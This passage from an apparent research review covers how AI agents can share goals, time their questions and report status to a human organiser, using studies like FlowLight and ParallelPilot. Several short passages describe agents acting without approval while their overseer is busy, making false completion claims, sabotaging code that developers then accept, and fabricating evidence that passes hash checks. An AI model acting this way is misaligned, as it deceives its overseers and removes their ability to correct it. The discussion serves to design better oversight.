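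Privacy becomes harder to protect as the record becomes more useful. The accessibility entry may reveal that a particular guest has a medical condition. The travel agent has to know who needs a taxi, but it doesn't need the diagnosis, and the catering agent may not need the guest's name. Limiting access to each part of an entry would reveal less, but it could also hide reasons that another agent needs in order to avoid a bad choice. The organiser may therefore have to write a less specific version, such as "two guests need a step-free route to lunch".

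The organiser's own goals can be sensitive too. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a persistent record could let managers monitor workers closely or judge them by goals a system has inferred. They recommend restricting which people and AI systems can see each goal. If the organiser thinks the head of department will read every provisional entry, she may record only the goals that look good and explain the rest to the agents in private messages.

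## Sharing attention and availability

An agent can answer some of its questions from a goal record, but it still has to choose when to ask the rest. A question that barely bothers the organiser while she waits for the kettle could break her concentration while she fits talks into the programme. If her agents know what she is doing, they can hold their questions for a better time.

### Attention and availability

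A person's attention state is what she is working on now and how much an interruption would disrupt it. Her availability is whether she is willing to take a question. The two can differ, as the organiser may not want to hear about catering even when she has nothing to do on the train home, while a head of department who is busy all day may still want staff to knock.

Agents have attention states too. An agent is available if it can safely take an instruction now. The organiser can redirect the venue agent without losing much while it is comparing brochures, but a new instruction when it is halfway through paying a deposit could leave her with a payment and no booking.

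People can declare either kind of information, or a system can infer it.

| | Declared | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | "I'm working on the programme until eleven" | She has been typing steadily for ten minutes |
| Availability | "Only urgent questions before noon" | She has ignored every message sent before noon |

People usually declare their state accurately but forget to update it. An inferred state updates automatically, but it can be wrong. It is also better evidence of attention than of availability, because typing shows that someone is busy but not whether she minds a question.

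### Estimating whether someone is interruptible

A calendar is the easiest evidence to use. Suppose the organiser's calendar lists a lecture from ten to eleven, and nine in ten of her listed lectures go ahead. If c, the burden of a question, is 0.6 during a lecture and 0.2 otherwise, the agent should estimate c for that hour as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. But calendars leave out most desk work, so the agent also needs evidence of what she does between appointments.

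Züger, Corley and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, describe a program that infers this from computer activity. It controls FlowLight, a small desk lamp that is green when the worker is available, red when busy, pulsing red when very busy and yellow when away. The final version works roughly as follows:

1. The program counts mouse clicks, mouse movement, scrolling and keystrokes, without recording which keys the worker presses.
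2. It gives each type of activity a weight and adds up the last three minutes.
3. It compares the total with the worker's own range over recent days. A total in the top 9% counts as busy.
4. It turns the lamp red only after more than three minutes of sustained activity, and keeps it red through short pauses. The lamp pulses if the worker has also been above the threshold for fifteen of the last thirty minutes.
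5. A meeting in the calendar also sets the status to busy, and the worker can change the status by hand.

Züger and colleagues arrived at this version after users complained about earlier ones. They first set the busy threshold at 13%, but technical writers objected that the lamp turned red too easily. A later version required a fixed number of clicks and key presses, which designers who worked mostly with the mouse struggled to reach.

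Activity still doesn't reliably show how hard someone is thinking. One worker reported that the lamp was mostly green while he debugged code, when interruptions were very disruptive, and sometimes red while he dealt with undemanding emails. Some managers wanted to set the lamp by hand because they had to be available most of the time, however busy they looked.

Typing speed also doesn't show when a piece of work ends, which may be the best time to interrupt. To find these boundaries, Adamczyk and Bailey showed 25 people recordings of three computer tasks (*If Not Now, When?*, 2004). The viewers noted where each large step ended, then where each smaller step within it ended. Their agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers recognised, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that viewers divided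 differently.

A program for the organiser could use cruder signs of a boundary, such as saving a file, sending an email or closing a document. It could then combine evidence from her schedule and her computer use. A listed lecture suggests she is unavailable, but if she is typing at her office computer at ten past ten, the lecture has probably not gone ahead.

### Interrupting at different moments of a task

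Adamczyk and Bailey tested their predictions on sixteen students, who corrected documents, summarised short video clips and searched for academic citations. The interruption was a full-screen window with the opening of a news story, and the student had to choose the right headline from three options. An experimenter watched the student's screen remotely and sent the window at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was in the middle of one. Each student also did one task of each type without interruption.

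The students rated each session from 0 to 5 on several scales. When interruptions came at the worst moments rather than the best, annoyance was 56% higher, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher, though time pressure stayed low throughout. Students also rated the interrupting program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments.

Those comparisons overstate the method's benefit, because few systems would deliberately choose the worst moment. A system that ignores timing is closer to the random condition. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but only the difference in time pressure between those two conditions was statistically significant. With sixteen students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

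Some of the difference may also come from the window. In the video task, the worst moment fell during the clip, so the window covered the picture while the student tried to read with the narration playing. A short message in the corner of the screen would disrupt the student less.

Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, although the software recorded times only to the nearest second. Mark and colleagues' email experiment likewise found more strain but no slowdown.

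The stage of the task may also matter. In a study of instant messages, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a message arrived early in a search than if it arrived late. A gap between two steps is therefore a poor time for an agent to ask a question if the person has just begun the task.

### Bounded deferral

Waiting for a break is risky because the break may not come in time. Bounded deferral therefore limits the wait. If the person is busy, the system holds the message until she reaches a break or the limit expires, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani) describes this as accepting a bounded delay in return for less disruption. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) gives a general mathematical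 treatment of how long the delay should be.

Suppose the organiser is working on the programme at 10:05 when two agents need answers from her. The library will release a room at 10:30 unless the venue agent confirms it, and the agent needs her approval for the fee. The catering agent is asking whether she prefers round tables, and the caterer needs an answer by five.

The venue agent allows two minutes for her reply and three to confirm the room, so its limit is 10:25. The catering agent sets its limit at 4:30. If she saves the programme and gets up at 10:15, both agents can ask their questions then. If she is still working at 10:25, the venue agent interrupts her. The catering agent can keep waiting, or it might add its question to the venue agent's message, since she has already lost her place in the programme.

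The benefit of waiting depends on how often breaks occur. Suppose they come at random, every fifteen minutes on average, and c is 0.6 while she is working and 0.2 at a break. The chance of a break between 10:05 and 10:25 is about 74%. The expected burden of the venue agent's question is then 0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.6, or about 0.3, half the burden of asking at once. The catering agent is almost certain to find a break before 4:30, so its question has an expected burden of about 0.2.

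Some requests shouldn't wait. Suppose a speaker is stranded at a station, and each minute of delay does 0.05 of harm. Waiting another minute to ask the question has about a one in fifteen chance of reducing the burden by 0.4, an expected reduction of less than 0.03. The travel agent should ask immediately, because the delay would do more harm than that.

A limit also has to allow for how the person receives messages. If the organiser silences her phone during lectures, a message sent at 10:25 won't reach her until eleven. Her agents would need an alternative, such as contacting a deputy or asking the library for another hour. Adamczyk and Bailey suggest that a system look for a suitable moment within the time a message allows and then use the least intrusive cue that will get the person's attention.

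### The FlowLight field study

Züger and colleagues installed the FlowLight lamp for 449 people at 15 sites of a multinational company, in 12 countries. Participants logged in-person interruptions for a week before the lamp was installed, had a week to get used to it, and then logged interruptions for another week.

Only 36 people kept logs complete enough to compare. Their average number of interruptions fell from 4.1 to 2.2 a day, and the number they rated as severe fell too. The paper gives the reduction as 46% in one place and 49% in another. Of the 183 people who answered a survey after at least four weeks, 59% said they had fewer interruptions at bad moments and 20% disagreed. Two months after installation, 86% of users were still running the program.

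The study had no comparison group, and people may have logged less carefully the second time. The lamp's colour alone also seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. In the activity logs of 47 users, the status was busy or very busy about 14% of the time, or 23% of the time they were not away. If interruptions had been spread evenly over the time people were not away, they would have fallen by about 23%, not by nearly half, even if colleagues had never disturbed anyone under a red light.

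Another explanation, from participants, was that the lamps made people think harder about whether to interrupt. Some colleagues began asking "are you available?" even when the light was green, or sent an email instead. That would be a real benefit, but it comes from a change in office manners as well as from knowing who is busy.

### From colleagues to agents

A software agent doesn't need a physical light to show whether someone is available, because it can check the person's status before every message. Züger and colleagues chose a light partly because earlier programs that displayed availability on a computer screen had not reduced in-person interruptions, probably because people hid the window and forgot about it. An agent can also obey the status every time, whereas only 60% of survey respondents agreed that their colleagues respected the light.

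However, an agent that always obeyed the light could be worse than a colleague at deciding when to interrupt. Thirty-five percent of the 23 people interviewed mentioned, without being asked, that colleagues still interrupted them about important matters. One interviewee described looking at both the light and the person's face before deciding whether to interrupt. An agent that can't see the person's face needs a deadline and an estimate of the harm a delay would cause.

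This change in behaviour doesn't automatically carry over to agents. A colleague who notices a red light may realise she can answer her own question, while an agent that only checks the status will ask the same question later. To get a similar benefit, a designer would have to make the agent search the goal record for the answer while it waits.

A green light can also cause problems, as about a quarter of the interviewees found that it encouraged visits. With agents, it could trigger a burst of questions, because all three workshop agents would detect the same break and send everything they had been holding. One agent should collect the questions, remove duplicates and put the most urgent first.

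Activity-based estimates may be especially unreliable for people who supervise agents. Someone checking a catering contract or an agent's plan reads a lot and types little, so a program like FlowLight would probably classify her as available. The next approval request would then arrive while she was still concentrating on the last one.

### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent could also learn from how a person responds to its actions. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded twenty people aged 20 to 30 working with an agent in a web browser. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choosing. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. The 400 recordings form a dataset called CowCorpus.

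People stepped in to correct mistakes, enforce a preference, or handle menus and other page elements that the agent couldn't operate. Some preferences emerged only during the work. For example, a person who asked for toothpaste might not think to specify a brand until the agent picked the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they gave control back:

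- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and traded control back and forth.
- "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in.
- "Collaborative" users made short, earlier corrections and consistently handed control back.

The researchers set the sorting program to find four groups, which average only five people each in a sample of twenty. The descriptions of the groups are plausible, but a larger sample might divide differently.

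They then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. They left out the hands-off group because it provided no interventions to learn from. People had intervened in 37 of the 251 test steps. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Guo and colleagues report.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 | Accuracy |
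|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no intervention" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |

The paper's headline result is that training improved accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. These are percentage-point gains over untrained models, which were far less accurate than a rule of never predicting an intervention. The best trained model only equalled that rule's accuracy, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

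Accuracy is misleading here, though, because an agent that followed the rule of never predicting an intervention would never ask a question. The trained Gemma model predicted as many interventions as GPT-4o with less than a quarter of the false alarms. If the agent asked a question at every predicted intervention and each question had a burden of 0.2, Gemma's sixteen questions would add up to 3.2, and each of the eight useful ones would have to save at least 0.4 to make up for it. Claude's 67 questions would add up to 13.4, so each of its twelve useful ones would have to save about 1.1. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might do better.

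Guo and colleagues put trained models into a working agent called PlowPilot, which asked the user to step in only when the model predicted that an intervention was likely. They invited the original participants back, but only four came, so they added twelve new people. Ratings on a questionnaire about effort, control, speed and similar matters averaged 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of the earlier agent.

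That comparison is mostly between different people, who were not assigned to the two agents at random. The earlier agent also required more constant watching, so PlowPilot's users may have liked having less to watch, whether or not the model picked the right moments to ask. A comparison with an agent that asked equally often but at random moments would have tested this. The researchers report ratings but not how many mistakes got through, which matters because the model missed most interventions in the test.

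Even a perfect version of this model would give an agent only part of the information it needs. It would predict that the organiser wants to change a hotel booking, but not that she is lecturing and can't do so until eleven.

### How rarely users share their availability

In the 1990s, LookOut already estimated how long a user would spend reading an email. Software that lets people tell their agents when they are free seems much rarer. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software analyse data together using charts and other visual displays. It counted both the people and the software as agents, 207 in all, and recorded what each communicated to the others.

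Only two of the 207 signalled whether they were available. One was a software agent, and the other was a person playing the part of software in an experiment. The human user did not share their availability with the agents in any of the 90 systems. Stähle and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, a switch that lets the user control when an agent's suggestions appear.

The gap may be smaller in other fields. Someone exploring a chart is usually in front of it and expecting the software to respond, so her availability is rarely in doubt. Availability matters more when agents work for hours while the user does something else. The review also left out robots and covered only published research.

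A simple statement of availability may be enough to start with. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions when the researchers told it the user was very busy. An organiser could already write "urgent questions only until noon" in the shared record, without any sensors.

### Surveillance, delays and avoided objections

A record of when someone is busy also shows when they aren't. In the FlowLight survey, 14% of respondents agreed that the lamp made them feel exposed, and one interviewee worried that colleagues would see a yellow light and assume he wasn't working. Agents could make this worse by storing every change of status, which would give an employer a detailed timesheet.

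To time a question, the catering agent needs to know only that the organiser is busy until about eleven, not why. A program on her own computer could work this out, share the result and delete the activity counts. More accurate estimates might require more intrusive data, such as which application she is using or signals from body sensors. Züger and colleagues hope to add both, but they found no significant difference in interruptions or survey answers between the three versions of their program, so a rough estimate that the organiser can correct may be good enough.

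Wrong predictions can also delay urgent requests. The limit restricts this harm when the agent has the deadline right. If the catering agent wrongly predicts that the organiser will be busy all day, it will still ask her at 4:30 about the tables. But the limit won't help if the venue agent misreads the library's deadline as 10:30 tomorrow. An agent that is unsure of a deadline should therefore set an earlier limit, and the organiser could list subjects, such as stranded speakers, that should always reach her at once.

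A more serious problem would be agents learning to avoid asking someone who would have objected. Suppose the travel agent is 80% sure that the organiser wants the extra hotel rooms. Under the earlier rule, it should ask her if c is 0.2 but book without asking if c is 0.6, so a lecture that raised c to 0.6 would give it a reason to act without her. An agent trained to finish tasks with few interruptions might then learn to make its doubtful bookings while she is teaching.

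The calculation is wrong because it omits the option of asking later. Booking now is worth 0.4 and asking during the lecture is worth 0.2, but asking afterwards is worth 0.6, minus any loss from the delay. The agent should wait unless the delay would lose more than 0.2. For actions that require her permission, a designer can go further and let the agent postpone its request while she is busy, but never act without her approval. Agents would then sometimes sit idle.

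That rule doesn't address what agents learn from her silence. A model trained on interventions has data only on the objections people made. If the organiser overlooks a bad booking, it counts in the data as one she accepted, and the model becomes less likely to ask about the next one. The hands-off users in CowCorpus may have been satisfied, inattentive or unwilling to bother, and the recordings of their actions don't show which.

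To find out, the agent could pick a few of the decisions it made without asking and show them to her when she is free. If she would have refused one in five, it should ask more often, even if she has rarely complained.

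## Sharing status and progress

An agent that knows what the organiser wants and when she is free still has to tell her how its work is going. Suppose that by four o'clock on Thursday afternoon she has heard nothing from the travel agent or the catering agent since lunch. The travel agent is comparing fares and needs no help. The catering agent asked her at two o'clock to choose a replacement for a dish the caterer has withdrawn, but the question is in a window she hasn't opened. She starts to worry about the travel agent, stops it and spends ten minutes reading its log, while the catering agent is still waiting for her answer.

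She stepped in where she wasn't needed and left alone an agent that needed her, because both agents were silent and she couldn't tell which one needed help. Status is whether a piece of work is running, waiting for an answer, stuck, failed or done, along with the evidence for it.

### What a status report carries

A full report has four parts, and a short message often includes only one of them.

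| Part | Travel agent at 4 p.m. | Catering agent at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Running, with nine of eleven return journeys planned | Waiting since 2 p.m. |
| Evidence | Nine itineraries in the shared folder | The caterer's email withdrawing the mushroom tart |
| Next step | Will pay for the tickets at five | Will order nothing until it has an answer |
| What it needs | Nothing | A choice between two dishes by 5:30 |

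The organiser uses the present state to decide whether to look at an agent, and the evidence helps her judge whether to believe the agent's report. Knowing the next step gives her a chance to object before the agent takes it. If the travel agent reported only that it had planned nine journeys, she wouldn't know that it was about to spend money.

Accurate status reports let a supervisor help a stuck agent without checking on the others. Suppose ten agents have been silent for a long time and one of them is stuck. Rescuing the stuck agent is worth 1 unit to the supervisor, and checking on any agent uses up 0.2. Without reports, checking a silent agent gains 0.1 on average, which is less than it uses, so she should leave them all alone and let the stuck one wait. Checking all ten would use 2 units to gain 1. With accurate reports, she would check only the stuck agent, for a net gain of 0.8.

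### Handing work back

The agent also needs to know the current status. As in the fire extinguisher example, a robot that takes back control from a person may not know what has changed. Kortenkamp and colleagues give two more examples: the person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot is relying on, or left a tool at a slightly different angle.

Their main remedy was for the robot to keep monitoring while the person worked. Their software separated the skills that act on the world from those that detect changes in it, so the robot could stop acting but still check off each step as the person completed it. If its usual sensor couldn't detect a step, the robot could use another, such as a camera to watch a person throw a manual switch when the electrical one was disabled. When it resumed work, it rechecked only what the person's actions were likely to have affected.

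Sensors can't detect everything, so the person also has to be able to correct the robot's beliefs. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted both sides to exchange status, goals, beliefs and intentions at the handover, but they recognised that people may not know what to tell a robot. They proposed showing the person what the robot believes, what it still needs to know and what it saw the person do. They had begun to try these early ideas in a simulated space station, but they report no user study.

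The travel agent faces the same problem after the organiser changes two speakers' hotel bookings by phone. It can find the change by comparing the hotel's booking page with its own list, but it can't find the receptionist's spoken promise of a late check-in. If the agent shows the organiser its updated list before going on, she may notice that the promise is missing. Her reply could have the same four parts as an agent's report: she has moved two speakers, the hotel's email confirms it, she will ring the taxi firm herself, and she needs the agent to change their trains.

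### Observable, predictable and directable

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives designers a more general way to decide what people and robots should share. It starts from how each depends on the other and requires support for observability, predictability and directability. This means each side should be able to see the other's relevant state, anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them, and influence what it does.

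The organiser can observe the travel agent if it reports nine finished itineraries, predict it if she knows that it will pay at five, and direct it if she can make it wait until six. The agent must also be able to detect that she has moved two speakers, predict whether she will ring the taxi firm, and ask her for a decision.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" dependencies, which the joint work can't do without, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. The travel agent has a hard dependency on the session times because it can't choose trains without them. It could book taxis to the library without knowing that the venue agent is unsure about the building, but if it knew, it might hold off paying. Much status information meets only soft dependencies, so a designer who lists only what each agent strictly requires will leave it out.

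In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that one party can give help only if the other can accept it. If the organiser needs to know an agent's status, the agent must be able to report it, and if she is to suggest a better route, its planning software must accept suggestions. They criticise most work on mixed initiative for concentrating on who controls a task, when the parties may depend on each other throughout.

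Solving one dependency can create another. In the 2014 paper's example, a guide dog helps a blind person get around, but the person now has to direct the dog. Similarly, status reports let the organiser leave her agents alone, but she then depends on the reports being current and true.

### What developers miss when they run several agents

Software developers who run several coding agents at once already have the organiser's problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them, all from the researchers' own organisation, and asked them to share their screens and walk through a real project. Most kept two to four agents running, typically starting another while they waited for the first.

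All 14 developers described extra work coordinating and monitoring the agents. Ten arranged their windows to see every agent at a glance, while four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Either way, they often missed an update when they looked elsewhere. One developer couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window. Seven kept text files of decisions and results to help them resume work.

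The developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but they were what the developers missed most often. Some returned to a window to find that an agent had been waiting for them, as the catering agent had.

Long and colleagues grouped the developers' habits into five practices, called PILOT: planning the work, isolating agents from one another, logging what they do, observing their state, and triaging (deciding which agent needs attention first). They then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports all five alongside a developer's existing software.

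Before work starts, a language model looks for tasks that depend on one another or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. The developer can revise the plan. While the agents work, the tool saves a full record of each session and writes two summaries of it, one of moderate length and one short enough to fit on a dashboard card. The dashboard sorts the cards into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A card blinks when its agent has a question, hits an error or has been inactive for too long.

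### The ParallelPilot experiment

Sixteen developers from the same company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in an 80-minute session. Each worked for up to 20 minutes on a dating app and up to 20 on a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. Long and colleagues varied the order and which tool was used for which app. Each app came with six tickets, or small programming jobs, including two that required changes to the same file and two that had to fit together.

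The table gives averages. Ratings are out of 7, and "reliable" means the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
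| Feeling of constant context switching | 3.81 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

With ParallelPilot, ticket throughput rose by 63%, and developers supervised about one more agent at peak. Of the 16 developers, 14 finished all six tickets with it, compared with eight without it. Fourteen preferred it to their usual set-up. One of the other two found the experiences similar, and the other disliked the setup work and worried about giving up control.

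Better status reports can't be credited with the whole 63%, because ParallelPilot also planned the work and kept the agents from interfering with each other. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed and in throughput. Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link between that improvement and how much they produced. Correlations among 16 people are weak evidence, but they suggest that the plan contributed more to output and the dashboard more to the experience of supervising.

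Some of the benefit may not require the tool. Developers watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using ParallelPilot, and six of the eight who used it first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking Copilot which tasks would touch the same files. This probably reduced the measured difference between working with and without the tool.

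### Why better monitoring did not bring more control

Developers using ParallelPilot reported that they became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not at changing what it did. The dashboard showed them when an agent had stopped or asked a question. To judge whether a busy agent was taking the right approach, they still had to read its code and reasoning, and they redirected it by typing into the same terminal as before. In the terms of coactive design, ParallelPilot made the agents easier to observe but gave people no new way to direct them.

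The dashboard may also have weakened developers' own understanding of the work. Two developers said they normally refreshed their memory of each agent's task and worked out its progress whenever they switched to it. A third described "giving up my internal representation" of the work when the dashboard did the tracking. A developer who has lost that understanding may see at once that an agent needs help but not know what to tell it.

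The organiser could end up in the same position. A card saying that the catering agent needs a choice of dish by 5:30 brings her to the right window and tells her the agent's state and need. But if it doesn't mention that one of the dishes contains nuts, or that two speakers are allergic to them, she lacks the evidence for a good decision and can choose badly even if she answers promptly.

The experiment had too few participants to show that perceived control stayed the same. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives a 95% range for the change from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 1.3. Perceived control may therefore have improved moderately, though probably by less than the 2.56-point gain in noticing when agents needed attention.

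The short tasks matter more, because nobody had to return to an agent after lunch or a weekend, when losing their mental picture of the work might do the most harm and a saved summary might help most. Developers who finished all six tickets had no more work to do, which limited how large a gain the study could detect. The developers also didn't have to review the code. Long and colleagues checked that each ticket reported as complete corresponded to a change in the code, but did not measure how well developers verified those changes. The higher throughput could therefore include more mistakes.

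### Sharing what the agent will do next

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested reporting of the agent's intentions, the part of a status report that ParallelPilot's dashboard emphasised least. Sixty people played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which the player and a software agent share a kitchen and fetch and cook ingredients to serve as many dishes as possible. Each person played fifty 50-second games.

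Half of the players saw only the kitchen and the orders, while the other half also saw the agent's intentions, from its overall goal down to its immediate movements. The players who saw the intentions trusted the agent more and thought it contributed more to the team. They pressed fewer keys but carried out as many useful actions, such as picking up ingredients and serving dishes, which suggests that they wasted fewer moves.

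Seeing the agent's intentions made players more confident in it but did not improve their scores. The agent followed a fairly basic planning program, and teams tended to score higher when players thought it contributed less, so relying on it may have been a poor strategy.

Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that sharing intentions makes an agent more acceptable, but they did not measure acceptance directly. They inferred players' willingness to hand over control from their belief that the agent contributed more. But sharing intentions changed players' perception of the agent's contribution more than it changed the contribution itself. The evidence on trust is also weak. Two of the four trust scales differed significantly between groups (p = 0.019 and p = 0.028), and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

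Knowing an agent's next step is likely to be more useful when a person has time to act on it. A player has a second or two to respond to a cook heading for the onions, while an organiser who learns at four that the travel agent will pay at five has an hour to stop the payment. The experiment doesn't test that benefit, but it gives a reason to measure whether people catch an agent's mistakes, since their trust in the agent can rise without any improvement in the result.

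### Tying progress to evidence

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that puts more weight on evidence. The program shows all of a person's projects on one screen, each with a progress bar and a colour that marks a blocker, a decision for the user or missing evidence. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a "receipt" that gives the result, the supporting files, any blockers and the next step. These correspond closely to the four parts of a status report.

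Each project has a checklist that defines when the project is done and gives every item a share of the total. A separate agent writes the checklist, so the agents doing the work can't choose the standard they report against. Before counting a receipt, the Desk checks that it refers to current checklist items and that its supporting files are stored in the project. It also checks that the files match their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If a file later changes, the Desk keeps the last valid figure and flags the project.

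In a demonstration with made-up data, a progress bar showed a research project at 58.4%. Receipts supported 47 points of that, and the other 11.4 came from an agent's earlier estimate, which the bar showed in a lighter shade with its date. One checklist item was worth 30% of the project and required 30 test runs, so when an agent submitted a receipt for six more runs, progress rose six points to 64.4%. The bar can reach 100% only when every item has passed and the project has been accepted.

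Ye and colleagues began using the Desk in September 2026, and about 30 members of their laboratory now use it. On 3 November, one workspace held 36 projects, ten of them blocked or waiting for a decision. The researchers use it to review overnight work and to resume projects after time away. In one hardware project, the saved history showed that only one of two designs had met the timing requirement, so they kept that one.

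The same project shows why a count of successes can mislead. Its components had passed all 30 checks, but the Desk put the project at 25% because nobody had finished integrating them and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. For the workshop, "eleven of eleven hotel rooms booked" could likewise hide that the speakers have no way home.

So far the evidence comes from the researchers' use of their own invention, and they plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table. A figure such as 58.4% is also only as meaningful as the checklist behind it. If the agent that wrote the checklist gave the test runs twice the weight they deserve, every new run would move the progress bar too far, even though the receipts were accurate.

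### Noise, hidden detail and false reports

Status messages can interrupt people as much as questions do. If three agents each report every ten minutes, the organiser will get 144 messages in an eight-hour day. The usual solution is to put routine status where she can look at it, and to alert her only when an agent needs something and she is available. ParallelPilot works roughly this way, and Magentic-UI also uses status indicators. But the developers in the ParallelPilot study had two large monitors besides a laptop and no other work to do, so the study can't show how distracting a blinking card would be to someone writing a workshop programme.

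A short summary also leaves things out, and the reader can't tell what. ParallelPilot addresses this by linking each card to a longer summary and to the agent's terminal. The links help only people who follow them, and one developer reported being less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply when the dashboard showed the plan. Long and colleagues suggest varying the detail with the task, because a change to the structure of a database needs closer review than a corrected typing error. The organiser's dashboard could therefore show the cancellation terms of a catering contract on the card itself, but only a running total for taxis.

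The most serious objection is that an agent's status report may be false. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered false claims of completion. When an agent in ParallelPilot reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result and moves the task to "Done" only once the developer confirms it. But someone who confirms dozens of finished tasks may start to do so without checking, as people do with permission prompts.

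Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. Long and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, *Coding with "Enemy"*, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

The Desk's file checks automatically catch some false reports, such as a receipt that cites a missing file. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the agent cited, but not that its contents are true. An agent that invented a test result could save it in a file, compute the hash and submit a valid receipt.

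Evidence is stronger when it comes from someone other than the agent that did the work. If the travel agent writes "hotel booked", that adds little to its report, but a confirmation that the hotel sends directly to the organiser would be hard for the agent to get wrong. If no outsider can confirm a result, a second agent could repeat the check, though two agents using the same model might make the same mistake. The organiser could then save her own checks for the bookings that would be hardest to replace.

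## Whether shared goals make questions fewer and more informative

A shared goal record should prevent unnecessary exchanges and improve the questions that remain, but only if four premises hold:

1. Many requests arise because the agents don't know the person's goals.
2. People and agents can put that knowledge in a record.
3. Agents will apply the record correctly.
4. Keeping the record up to date takes less effort than the exchanges it prevents.

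If the organiser records that guests who have difficulty walking must be able to attend, the venue agent needn't ask whether stairs matter, and the travel agent needn't ask about taxis. But the entry will save her little time if most of the agents' messages are about deposits and passwords. It will come too late if she thinks of those guests only after the venue agent has signed a contract. It could do harm if the venue agent takes it to mean that a ramp at the door is enough, even in a building with no lift. Even a correct entry isn't worth keeping if she spends longer maintaining it than she would have spent answering questions.

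### What makes a question informative

Suppose the organiser tells the venue agent to book somewhere near the station and doesn't say why. The agent assumes she has one of three purposes: step-free access from the platform (probability 0.4), a low price (0.3) or letting speakers catch early trains (0.3). It could ask which purpose applies, or only whether she needs step-free access. It could also ask how many people are coming, although the record already gives the number as forty.

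Information theory measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected information in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Asking for the purpose yields 1.57 bits. Asking only whether the purpose is access yields 0.97 bits, because it combines the other two purposes into a single answer with probability 0.6. Asking for the head count yields no information, because only one answer is possible.

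Suppose that a conference centre is the best venue for step-free access, while a school hall is best for both a low price and early trains. The right venue is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the agent should book the school hall, which is right 60% of the time. Either of the first two questions would always lead it to the right venue, so each has a value of information of 0.4. The extra 0.60 bits from asking about the purpose distinguish a low price from early trains, but the booking is the same for both.

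| Question | Bits | Value if the school hall suits two purposes | Value if each purpose needs a different venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purpose applies? | 1.57 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Do you need step-free access? | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How many people are coming? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A record can even raise the value of the next question while reducing the information it yields. If an entry rules out price as the reason, the two remaining reasons, access and early trains, have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Asking about purpose then yields 0.99 bits instead of 1.57, but the question's value rises from 0.40 to 0.43 because the agent is less sure which venue to book. A "more informative" question should therefore mean one whose answer is likely to improve a decision.

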